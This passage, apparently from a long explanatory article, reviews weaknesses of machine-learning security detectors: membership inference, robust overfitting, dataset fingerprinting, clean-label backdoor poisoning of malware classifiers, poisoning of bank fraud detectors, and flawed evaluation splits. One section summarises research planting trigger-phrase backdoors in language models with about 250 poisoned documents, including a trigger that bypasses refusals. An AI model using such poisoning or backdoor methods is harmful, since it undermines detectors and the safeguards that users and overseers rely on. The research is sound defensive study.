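| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and a pretrained model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Purchase-100, original training | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 31% |
| Purchase-100, less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 8% |

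When the researchers first reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy fell only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but the loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.9. The original model had been far more confident about its training images than about new ones. A detector's developers could miss much of this risk if they compared only accuracies.

These measurements still favour the attacker, because the researchers set the thresholds using the target model's own training data. A real attacker would have to set them using shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, precision averaged 91% if 10% of candidates were members and 67% (with a standard deviation of 35 points) if 1% were. The attack also flagged quite different sets of images across training runs, so a single run is poor evidence about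 any one record.

Purchase-100 is closer to banking data than photographs are, but models trained on it sort purchases into 100 classes and do not detect fraud. Carlini and colleagues also consider the dataset too simple to support general conclusions about privacy.

Two other recent papers give reason to be cautious about how well the attacks work. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) compared 61 combinations of attack and dataset and found that only 16 would keep a precision of at least 95% if 10% of candidates were members. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested LiRA without assuming that the attacker knew how the target was trained, what its data looked like or what share of candidates were members. LiRA then identified only 0.17% of CIFAR-10 members without false positives.

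Attacks that infer whether a record was in the training data are improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that identifies over 25% more training records than strong competitors at low false-positive rates. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that earlier tests of defences overlooked the most vulnerable records and understated leakage by an order of magnitude. Low average leakage therefore does not show that an unusual payment or a rare malware sample is protected from these attacks.

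### Do memorised samples make evasion easier?

Trained classifiers usually give similar inputs similar scores, so one that has memorised known malware will probably also catch slightly altered copies, unlike a detector that recognises only exact fingerprints. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) reports scores inflated by leakage between training and test data. When the leakage consists of near-copies, it can raise recall only if the detector catches those copies.

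Membership attacks that use only labels work because training examples tend to need larger changes than unseen examples before their predicted label changes. If malware detectors behave the same way, a small edit to a training sample would be less likely to evade detection than the same edit to a new sample. A large edit, such as packing the file, could still move the training sample well outside the region the detector has memorised.

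Overfitting helps an attacker more directly by making a detector miss more new attacks, whatever the attacker knows about the model. Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels also showed that overfitting can make a network vulnerable to deliberate changes to its input, but the experiment used a simple artificial task.

### Overfitting in adversarial training

Stronger evidence that overfitting makes evasion easier comes from adversarial training, which alters each training example to fool the model and then trains the model on the altered version. The model should learn to resist such changes, but it can overfit to the altered examples.

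In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice and Wong (2020) tracked an image classifier's robust test error through this process. Robust test error is the share of test images the classifier misclassified after a ten-step, gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. It fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, which came after 100 passes through the training data. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the classifier kept improving on altered training images.

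The additional training let the attack succeed on about 82 more images in every 1,000. Rice and Wong contrast this "robust overfitting" with ordinary deep learning, where long training often does surprisingly little harm to test performance. Developers who test a detector only on unaltered examples don't measure robust error, so they may not notice that extra training has made the detector easier to evade.

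Later researchers have offered several explanations. *On robust overfitting* (2023) focuses on the distribution of altered examples that adversarial training produces. It cites earlier work that links robustness on new data to flat minima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its loss. It also cites papers that reduce the overfitting by smoothing the model or using activation functions with low curvature.

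These findings concern small pixel changes. A malware author can make much larger edits but must keep the program working, so robust error on images does not predict how often malware would evade a detector.

### Identifying the training dataset

Even if individual records leak little, an attacker may be able to tell that a model was trained on a particular collection. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, found that the amount of evidence needed to infer membership differs by more than an order of magnitude between a single document and a whole collection. Weak signals from many documents can add up, but so do systematic differences between collections, which can look like evidence of membership however many documents the researchers test.

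*idSCD* uses some of these differences as a fingerprint. The method works on text classifiers and has three main steps. First, the researchers train a reference model on the dataset they are looking for. Next, they measure how strongly the reference model and the inspected model associate each of many keywords with each class. For keyword *u* and class *y*, the score is

*C*(*u*, *y*) = sim(*u*, *y*) − min sim(*u*, *y*′)

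where "sim" is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the keyword and the class, and the minimum is over all classes *y*′. If a keyword has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two classes, its scores are 0.2 and 0. Finally, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two models' full lists of scores. A high correlation suggests that the inspected model was also trained on the dataset.

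The researchers tested the method on three groups of datasets, using a small language model with 14 million parameters. It had an AUC of 0.980 on datasets about emotions, about 8% better than the strongest competing method. It beat all competitors by more than 60% on medical texts, but was about 3% worse than the best of them on datasets used to identify a writer's native language. The medical result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers split one collection into five sets with different topics. The number of cases was also small. The three native-language datasets, for example, provided only 18 member and 18 non-member observations, many of them from the same models.

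A match does not prove that the model learned from that exact dataset, because a similar dataset may leave similar associations. The method also requires access to the model's internal values and a reference model built from the same pretrained model. An attacker with that much access could search the detector for shortcuts directly, so the fingerprint may be more useful to an auditor checking where a model's training data came from than to an attacker.

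Attackers without access to the model's internal values would benefit more from knowing the dataset, because they could train a substitute detector on it. *idSCD* suggests that weaker versions based on a model's outputs might be possible, but it tests neither those versions nor any security models. Prompt filters would be a plausible target because they classify text, but flow records contain no keywords to compare. Reducing overfitting might not remove the fingerprint, because it comes from dataset-specific correlations that can persist in a model with no generalization gap.

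### Why rare attacks may require memorisation

Defenders can't necessarily solve these problems by preventing all memorisation. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that a model may have to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. He counts an example's label as memorised if the model predicts that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so if the example were left out of training.

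The argument depends on data having a "long tail", meaning many rare kinds of case that together make up a substantial share. A training set may contain just one example of such a kind. The training algorithm can't distinguish an oddity that will never recur from the only sample of something that will. Memorising an oddity does little harm, but failing to memorise a useful rare example will lead to mistakes on similar cases later.

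Malware collections have a long tail of rare families. EMBER2024, for example, contains thousands of families with only a few files each. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 families with one file each, and each family accounts for 1 in 100,000 future attacks, so that together they make up 1% of attacks. A detector that learned only patterns shared by many files could miss most of that 1%, while one that memorised the single examples might catch some of it.

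*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but cautions that the theoretical results may not extend to more typical datasets and that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. This may apply to malware, because malware authors often reuse and recombine code, but it still needs testing there.

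Feldman's argument implies a conflict between detection and privacy. The examples a detector most needs to memorise are also the easiest to identify through membership inference, because including or removing them changes the model most. A custom tool from a single intrusion could be both the defender's only example of an attack and the file an attacker most wants to confirm is in the training data. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples, may protect such a file but cause the detector to miss later versions of the tool.

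Jebreel and Sánchez found that reducing overfitting left average accuracy almost unchanged or improved it, but their results do not rule out that it makes a detector miss rare attacks. A detector could miss every attack in a small tail with little effect on its average score, as with the new families in EMBER2024. Memorisation is also risky. *SoK* (2023) explains that, during training, a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group. A detector that memorises the only known sample of an attack may therefore also memorise a malicious file mislabelled as benign.

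## Can an attacker put the bias into the training data?

An attacker who can add examples to a detector's training data can create a shortcut instead of searching for one, and can choose one that is easy to add to an attack. The training algorithm learns a planted shortcut the same way it learns an accidental one, because both separate the classes and reduce the average loss.

A model trained on data an attacker has tampered with may have a backdoor, meaning that it works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. According to *Poison Training Data*, a catalogue entry from the US research organisation MITRE, attackers do not always need to change labels to create a backdoor.

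Attackers can also plant a shortcut in malicious examples and then stop using it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes early "red herring" attacks on systems that generated signatures for computer worms. The attacker added irrelevant features to worm samples, and the system learned to look for them. The attacker then left those features out of the worm meant to evade the system.

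### Where outsiders can add data

According to Severi and colleagues, security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and find it especially hard to cover the variety of harmless software. They often get files from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit files. Checking the incoming files takes specialised staff and tools. Researchers use similar sources. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* (2026) takes its samples from three public malware repositories and uses antivirus verdicts to label malware types.

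An outsider can submit files to these platforms but has little control over the verdicts of many independent antivirus engines. Severi and colleagues therefore study clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct label. The attacker submits harmless programs containing the trigger, and the engines label them benign. A detector trained on these programs may learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware to evade detection.

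Some network detectors learn what is normal from the traffic they monitor, so an intruder's traffic also becomes training data. Researchers have calculated theoretical limits on how far an attacker could shift one such detector. Fraudsters have a similar opportunity at banks, where the system eventually treats unnoticed fraud as genuine payments.

### A backdoor in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested clean-label attacks mainly on EMBER, the earlier Windows dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files. They chose the trigger's features and values using SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's verdicts.

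The table shows the percentage of malware containing the trigger that the poisoned detectors still caught. The researchers counted only malware that a clean detector had caught, so each figure would be 100% without the attack.

| Detector | What the attacker can do | Poisoned share of training data | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | Set any 8 features | 1% | Under 3% |
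| Neural network | Set any 32 features | 1% | 5% |
| LightGBM | Edit 17 features in real files | 1% | 56% to 59% |
| LightGBM | The same, using a substitute model | 1% | 55% |
| LightGBM | The same, with a fifth of the training data and a less conspicuous trigger | 1% | About 89% |
| LightGBM | The same | 4% | About 60% |
| Random forest for PDF files | Edit up to 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Linear classifier for Android apps | Add 30 features | 2% | 43% |

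The first two rows describe an attacker who can edit feature values directly, which nobody submitting real files can do. Most of EMBER's features are hashed (scrambled by a mathematical function), so an attacker can't easily produce a chosen value by editing a program. The later rows use only the 17 features that the researchers' editing tool could change reliably. This restriction made the attack less effective, but at a 1% share one trigger still hid 59% of the malicious files from the neural network.

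The researchers also checked whether edited files still worked. They tried to add triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs for each of two detectors. They could not add the trigger to some files, mostly because the files were already too large. Every benign program they edited kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the edited malware remained malicious. An attacker could therefore use about 75% of benign files and 47% of malware.

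A company would be unlikely to notice this attack from its usual test scores. In the experiments with LightGBM and unrestricted editing, accuracy on ordinary files and the false-positive rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. However, the attacker needs to know which features the detector uses. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) presents a later backdoor attack on malware classifiers that affects only certain samples.

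### The VirusTotal case

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a possible real-world case of poisoning. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to make "mutant" versions of one original file. Most of the mutants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as part of that family.

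MITRE concludes that the mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify this family. But the entry cites no sources, names no affected model and does not measure any change in a detector's errors. It lists the actor as unknown and gives no motive. Training on broken files labelled as ransomware might cause false alarms, but it would not obviously help anyone hide malware.

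The case suggests that outsiders have more influence over labels than a clean-label attack assumes. Whoever submitted the mutants did not control the antivirus engines but still got several vendors to label the files as ransomware, even though most did not run.

Clearer examples of poisoning come from outside security. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2024) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to manipulate Google's image search.

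### Poisoning a fraud detector

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated poisoning attacks on six fraud detectors, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. The attacker had access to 30 customers' accounts for two months and could control the number, amounts and times of fraudulent transfers. The attacker checked each planned transfer with a substitute detector. Transfers that the bank's detector accepted entered the training data as legitimate. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks, and the attacker gradually increased the amounts.

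An attacker with no knowledge of the bank's detector stole between about €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and how quickly the amounts rose. These are averages over three simulations with retraining every two weeks. The detectors caught at least one fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims, but often only after the attacker had taken some money. An attacker with a full copy of the detector stole up to €1.03 million. In the attacks without a full copy, accepted frauds apparently made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions.

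These sums don't measure what the attacker gained from poisoning, because each accepted transfer had to evade the detector before it could affect the training data. Separating evasion from poisoning would have required running the same attack against a detector that was never retrained, which the main experiment did not include. The amount stolen grew from week to week, but the attacker had planned to steal more each time.

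If poisoning mattered a great deal, we might expect more frequent retraining to help the attacker. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between retraining weekly and every two weeks, but the neural network was an exception. An attacker with a full copy of it stole €461,000 to €555,000 when the bank retrained it every two weeks, and €729,000 to €914,000 when the bank retrained it weekly. Poisoning may explain this difference, which appeared in only one of the six detectors.

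### Does existing bias make poisoning cheaper?

The simple Bayesian model that illustrated the "www." prefix also suggests why existing bias could help. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of benign and malicious files, and a pattern appears in *b* benign files and *m* malicious ones. An attacker wants the pattern to be *R* times as common in benign files as in malicious ones. Ignoring the small change in class size, the number of benign files to add is

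*k* = *Rm* − *b*

If 100 malicious and 100 benign files contain the pattern and *R* is 20, the attacker needs 1,900 files. If sampling bias has already put the pattern in 1,500 benign files, 500 are enough. A rare pattern takes even fewer files, only 95 if it appears in five files of each class.

Memorisation could further reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, because a model that learns from single examples may need to see a trigger only a few times. The memorisation that lets a detector recognise a rare malware family could also let it learn a planted pattern.

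The malware experiments provide only indirect and mixed evidence. Severi and colleagues compared conspicuous triggers with ones that blended into existing benign files by using features the detector already associated with harmless software. When the attacker could edit only 17 features, the blended trigger was much less effective, and LightGBM still caught 83% of the malware. With unrestricted editing, the blended trigger was very effective against the neural network.

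That network was generally harder to poison than LightGBM, and its designers had included dropout, which reduces overfitting. But the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the attack the same and vary only the dataset's bias or the model's tendency to memorise. Severi and colleagues did not run such a test, and Paladini and colleagues did not run one in their main experiment.

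### How many poisoned examples are enough?

How much work an attacker must do depends heavily on whether the attack requires poisoning a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. If a malware detector trains on 100 million files, a 1% share is a million files. If only the number matters, the 6,000 files that made up 1% of EMBER might be enough.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, although the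 largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They tested only a few simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

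None of this shows that 250 files or flows could poison a detector. In EMBER, 250 files would be about 0.04% of the training set. The smallest share Severi and colleagues discuss for their strongest attack is 0.25%, or 1,500 files. Poisoning that many made LightGBM worse than random guessing on malware with the trigger. The researchers kept the amount of clean data fixed in these tests, so the number and share of poisoned files rose together, and the results don't show which one matters.

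There are reasons to expect a difference. Souly and colleagues could write both the trigger and the response they wanted the model to learn, whereas a clean-label attacker has to produce working programs and rely on others to label them. Many features of files and flows, such as size, also have values common in ordinary data. In the simple model above, a dataset ten times larger would contain ten times as many malicious files with a common pattern, so the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned files. If the pattern stayed very rare, the number needed would barely change.

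The finding is most relevant to prompt filters built by fine-tuning language models, but the experiments tested how a model responds to a trigger, not whether a filter would miss an attack containing it.

### Filtering, source tracking and tests for triggers

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) divides defences into methods that detect poisoning in the data or the model, methods that repair a poisoned model, and training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data.

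Severi and colleagues tried three filters that remove suspicious training files. The most effective was an isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows results for 6,000 poisoned files and an attacker who can edit 17 features.

| Detector and trigger | Malware caught before filtering | Malware caught after filtering | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed |
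|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, conspicuous | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| LightGBM, blended | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 41% | Nearly 100% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, blended | 85% | 80% | 175 | 13,289 |

The filter found every file with the conspicuous trigger but almost none with the blended one. However, the blended trigger in this test hid only about one malicious file in six from the detector, so avoiding the filter made the attack much weaker. The researchers also assumed that the defender knew the attacker would target important features, and ran the filter on only the 32 most important ones. When they ran it on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

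Another of the three filters, based on spectral signatures, raised the neural network's detection of malware with the blended trigger from 85% to 97%, even though it removed only 904 poisoned files. It also discarded 45,000 benign files. On LightGBM, the same filter lowered detection from 83% to 79%.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports that filtering works against attackers who maximise a model's errors without considering the filter. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter, can choose less unusual examples. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists a 2018 paper titled *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), an earlier version of the article that cites Tay, recommends testing defences against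 adaptive attacks but warns that some of the attacks researchers study are impractical.

Fraud is hard to filter because the attacker imitates the customer. Paladini and colleagues found that anomaly detection brought no significant improvement. Their own defence takes real transfers, changes details that a fraudster can't easily imitate, such as the recipient and the connection, and adds the results to the training data, labelled as fraud. This almost completely stopped attacks on XGBoost when the attacker had limited knowledge. But it raised false positives by 13% to 83% across the detectors, and sometimes increased losses for a detector that combined a random forest with an anomaly detector.

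Defenders can also record where their data comes from. The 2022 survey of poisoning attacks and defences lists a 2017 proposal to use such records against poisoning. In the VirusTotal case, the burst of submissions and identical compile times could have alerted a company before it trained on the files. But a patient attacker could avoid such a burst by spreading submissions over many accounts and months. Tracking sources is also less useful to a bank, because fraudulent transfers come from real customers' accounts.

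Finally, defenders can examine the trained model for triggers. Neural Cleanse, as Severi and colleagues describe it, assumes that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach with a small change to the input. Its designers developed it for image classifiers with many classes to compare, and a detector with only two classes lacks that basis for comparison. An accidental shortcut can also let a small change turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, as "www." did for domain names, so the test might not show whether a shortcut was planted or accidental.

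## Why do high test scores hide these weaknesses, and which tests expose them?

A planted trigger and an accidental shortcut can both leave a detector's ordinary test score unchanged. An accidental shortcut stays hidden because a random test set contains the same accidental patterns as the training set, such as attacks that mostly come from one address range. Testing on more data from the same collection would only measure the misleading score more precisely.

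*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, even when the model's design and the training data stay the same. In attack detection, one of these models might rely on how attacks behave and another on where they come from. Engineers can't use the test scores to choose between them.

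### Thirty leading security papers

Arp and colleagues chose their thirty papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. The papers cover malware, network intrusions, vulnerable code and several other topics. Two of six reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped settle disagreements. When the reviewers were unsure, they decided in the paper's favour. The table shows the five most widespread problems. The last column comes from a later version of the survey, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024).

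| Problem | At least partly present | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 90% | 60% |
| Data leakage | 73% | 57% |
| Testing only in a laboratory setting | Over 50% | 47% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | Over 50% | 33% |
| No adequate account of attacks on the model itself | Over 50% | 17% |

Every paper had at least three of the ten problems, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances the reviewers found. Spurious correlations were fully present in 20% of the papers. That figure may be too low, because the reviewers often could not judge papers that did not try to explain their models' decisions.

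The team also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors and received replies from 49, who had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. On average, respondents agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the problems, and they accepted 2.8 on average. Authors who disliked the survey may have been less likely to reply. Respondents were especially unsure about leakage, with 44% neither agreeing nor disagreeing that it is easy to avoid.

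The thirty papers are not a random sample, because the team looked for prominent uses of machine learning. The survey also counts mistakes in method but does not measure how much each one raised a score or whether an attacker could exploit it. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues go further and describe a credibility crisis in networking research, but their article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed.

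### Overfitting the test itself

Engineers normally try several versions of a detector and keep the best. If they compare the versions on the test set, the winner's score will be too high, because it won partly by happening to suit those test cases. With *n* attacks in the test set and a true recall of *r*, the measured recall has a standard deviation of

√(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

A random fifth of the European card data contains about 98 frauds. If a detector's true recall is 80%, its measured recall on a test set that size has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The best of twenty equally good versions of the detector would, on average, score about 1.9 standard deviations above the true recall, or nearly 88%, if their errors were independent. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the overestimate would be smaller. A test set with a hundred times as many frauds would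 reduce the overestimate to less than one point.

Choosing the alarm threshold on the test set is a similar mistake. Arp and colleagues point out that a threshold that works well on test traffic may perform very differently on a real network, where traffic is more varied. To avoid this mistake, engineers set aside a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, make all their choices on it, and use the test set once at the end.

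Even a team that never looks at its test set can use knowledge that came from it if researchers have used the benchmark for years. Arp, Quiring and colleagues note in *Taking the Red Pill* that established benchmarks come with a history: earlier papers report which features and designs did well on the test data, and later researchers start from those.

Publication may make this worse, because if a new method has to beat the previous best score, methods that exploit accidental patterns in the dataset have an advantage over methods that ignore them. Arp and colleagues recommend adding experiments on more recent data from the same field, but they do not measure how much reusing a dataset for years raises scores.

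### Changing the split

A stricter split puts related examples either all in the training set or all in the test set, so a model cannot score well merely by recognising examples related to those it trained on. Time-ordered tests of malware detectors apply this to age by training on older samples and testing on newer ones. For network traffic, researchers could keep together all flows from the same recording, user or server, and how they group the flows can determine the result.

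Recent evidence comes from encrypted traffic classification, in which a model uses the sizes, directions and timing of a flow's packets to identify the application or type of service that produced it. These models are trained on the same kinds of recordings as intrusion detectors, although most of them are not meant to detect attacks.

*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) compares splits on two public datasets. 5G Traffic has 75 recordings, each of one application. CESNET-QUIC22 covers four weeks of traffic between many users and servers on a national research network. The table shows macro-F1 for the paper's own neural network and for AppScanner, a 2016 method that applies a random forest to packet-size statistics.

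| Split | 5G Traffic, neural network | 5G Traffic, AppScanner | CESNET-QUIC22, neural network | CESNET-QUIC22, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Whole recordings held out (whole days in CESNET-QUIC22) | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Latest flows held out | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| Whole servers held out | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

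All the stricter splits lowered the scores sharply on 5G Traffic, but only holding out servers did so on CESNET-QUIC22. Holding out users made no difference there, and the neural network scored 0.779 on that split.

The datasets differ because of how their creators collected them. In 5G Traffic, the recording a flow came from almost determines its application. In CESNET-QUIC22, every day contains every type of service, but the type depends strongly on the server. The models did not receive server addresses, so they had apparently learned traffic patterns specific to particular servers. A researcher who held out whole days would have seen no drop in score and could have wrongly concluded that the random split was harmless.

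Shortcuts explain only part of the fall from 0.992 to 0.567. Some applications appear in only one or two recordings, so holding out recordings can remove an application from training entirely. In one split, Zepeto was the only "metaverse" application in the training data, and the model had to recognise Roblox as the same type of service. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that two datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

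Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contradicts itself in places. It gives the network's score on the latest 5G flows as 0.433 in a table and 0.391 in the text. It also describes the split by users as a next step, although it already reports the result.

### Probing single identifiers

Sharma and colleagues propose a way to choose a split before training the main model. They train a small decision tree on a single identifier, such as the server's address, and score it under each possible split. A high score means that the identifier nearly determines the label, so a model can benefit from anything associated with that identifier. They recommend the split under which every such tree scores about as badly as always guessing the most common class.

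On a random split of 5G Traffic, a model using only the server's address scored 0.999, and one using only the recording's identifier scored 0.983. A model that had learned only to recognise recordings would therefore look almost perfect. When whole recordings were held out, the model using only the identifier inevitably scored 0, because no identifier in the test set appeared in training.

By the paper's own rule, however, holding out recordings is not strict enough. A probe using the server's address still scored 0.765, and one using the destination port scored 0.598, compared with a baseline of 0.056 for always guessing the most common class. Both beat the neural network. On CESNET-QUIC22, holding out servers lowered the address probe's score from 0.772 to 0.026, but a probe using the server's name still scored 0.791. The dataset's labels were derived from those names, so the name probe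 measures agreement with the labelling method and may never fall to the baseline.

The probes take seconds to run, so they are a practical first check. But they can test only identifiers that are still in the dataset, and dataset creators often remove identifiers. For example, the easily usable version of CIC-IoT2023, another public dataset, has no addresses, ports or timestamps. Probes also examine one identifier at a time, so they miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of identifiers.

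### Controlling how much the two sides share

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33 points for a linear classifier and by 32 points for ET-BERT, a neural network pretrained on packet data. When they hid addresses, ports and certain other identifiers from the models, the same change added only about 8 points. Most of the gain therefore depended on those identifiers. The remaining gain suggests that packets from the same machine also resemble each other in other ways.

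A similar problem arises when researchers split packets at random, because packets from the same flow can end up in both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues compared this with a split that kept each flow together. When they used one packet per flow, the two splits gave nearly the same accuracy. When they used all packets, accuracy with the random split was 17.8 points higher on ISCXVPN, a dataset of ordinary and VPN traffic, and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC, which contains malware and benign traffic.

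Keeping flows together still left scores inflated. Yu and colleagues next kept all flows started by the same machine on one side of the split. On USTC-TFC, this lowered the macro-F1 of YaTC, another pretrained network, from 99.1% to 75.2%. A linear classifier fell from 97.8% to 74.1%, so the more sophisticated model scored only 1.1 points higher on unfamiliar machines. On ISCXVPN, YaTC fell from 78.3% to 23.2%.

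Researchers can only split a dataset by something that varies within it. Almost all the attacks in the Internet-of-Things dataset CyberFlowIoT-GICAP came from one machine, so researchers could not hold out that machine and still have enough attacks to train on. Holding out whole recordings from this dataset did not remove the timestamp shortcut. A lower score under a stricter split does not identify the feature responsible or show whether an attacker could change it.

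### Comparing the detector with a simple rule

Arp and colleagues compared a complicated detector with a simple rule on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices such as cameras. The recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine other devices.

The complicated detector was Kitsune, which computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It reproduces unfamiliar input poorly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. A final autoencoder combines the results of the other 12.

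The simple rule used only the number of packets in a ten-second window. From a clean part of the recording, Arp and colleagues found the quartiles *Q*₁ and *Q*₃, which enclose the middle half of the counts. The rule treats packets as benign if the count for their window lies between

*Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) and *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

For example, if the middle half of the windows had between 100 and 140 packets, the rule would flag any window with fewer than 40 or more than 200.

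| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught at 0.1% false positives | Attack packets caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet-count rule | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The rule worked because the attack was extremely easy to spot. It began after 74 minutes and changed the packet rate sharply, while all benign activity seemed to stop. Arp and colleagues suspect that the dataset's creators merged separate recordings, and expect such an attack to make up a tiny share of the traffic in a real network.

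They caution that the result does not mean the rule could detect Mirai in practice, or that Kitsune could not detect other attacks. An intruder could probably evade the rule by sending packets at a normal rate. The experiment does not show that this would also fool Kitsune, because nobody established that Kitsune relied on the packet rate.

A simple model can also outperform a neural network by using a legitimate signal. When Sharma and colleagues held out whole recordings of 5G Traffic, decision trees that used 13 flow statistics scored 0.849, while the neural network scored 0.567. The researchers suggest that the trees did well because types of service, such as video streaming and online games, differ in how much data they send. When they relabelled the same flows by application instead, the trees' score fell to 0.604. This fits their explanation, since two applications of the same type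 may send similar amounts of data.

A dataset can be flawed even if a simple baseline scores poorly on it, because a complex model may find a shortcut that a simple rule cannot represent, such as a particular combination of fields.

### Explaining what a model relies on

Many explanation methods give each part of an input a relevance score, which estimates how much that part contributed to the verdict. Arp and colleagues used these scores to find the artefacts that VulDeePecker relied on. They listed the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet and counted how often each token appeared on these lists. The placeholder "INT1" was on 71% of the lists and an opening bracket was on 61%, but Arp and colleagues still found the explanations hard to interpret.

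Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for network traffic in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*. A relevance score may highlight certain bytes in a packet, but only someone who knows the protocol can tell whether those bytes are a sensible basis for a verdict. An explanation can also look plausible without reflecting how the model works. They therefore recommend checking that repeated explanations of the same input agree, and that deleting the highlighted parts changes the verdict.

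*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a method that produces a decision tree imitating the whole model, for a person to read. If the first branch divides traffic by a field unrelated to the attack, the model has probably learned a shortcut. However, the tree is only an approximation. If it agrees with the model on 95% of cases, it does not reliably explain the model's decisions on the other 5%, which could include the most important attacks. A tree small enough to read also leaves out details.

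*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) applies Trustee to four models trained on traffic from a network at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The top parts of the four resulting trees were identical and used the time-to-live value. The researchers inspected the network and found that almost all the machines generating benign traffic had the same value because the network has a flat structure.

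They also tried SHAP and LIME, which both score individual features. The results were consistent with the shortcut, but the researchers considered them insufficient to prove that the models had learned it. After they dealt with the time-to-live value, new trees revealed a second shortcut, based on the TCP window size at the start of a connection. They changed the data collection again and then saw no obvious shortcuts. They may have missed the second shortcut at first because the stronger one dominated the trees, and weaker ones could have remained after the last round.

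### Measuring how much a field reveals

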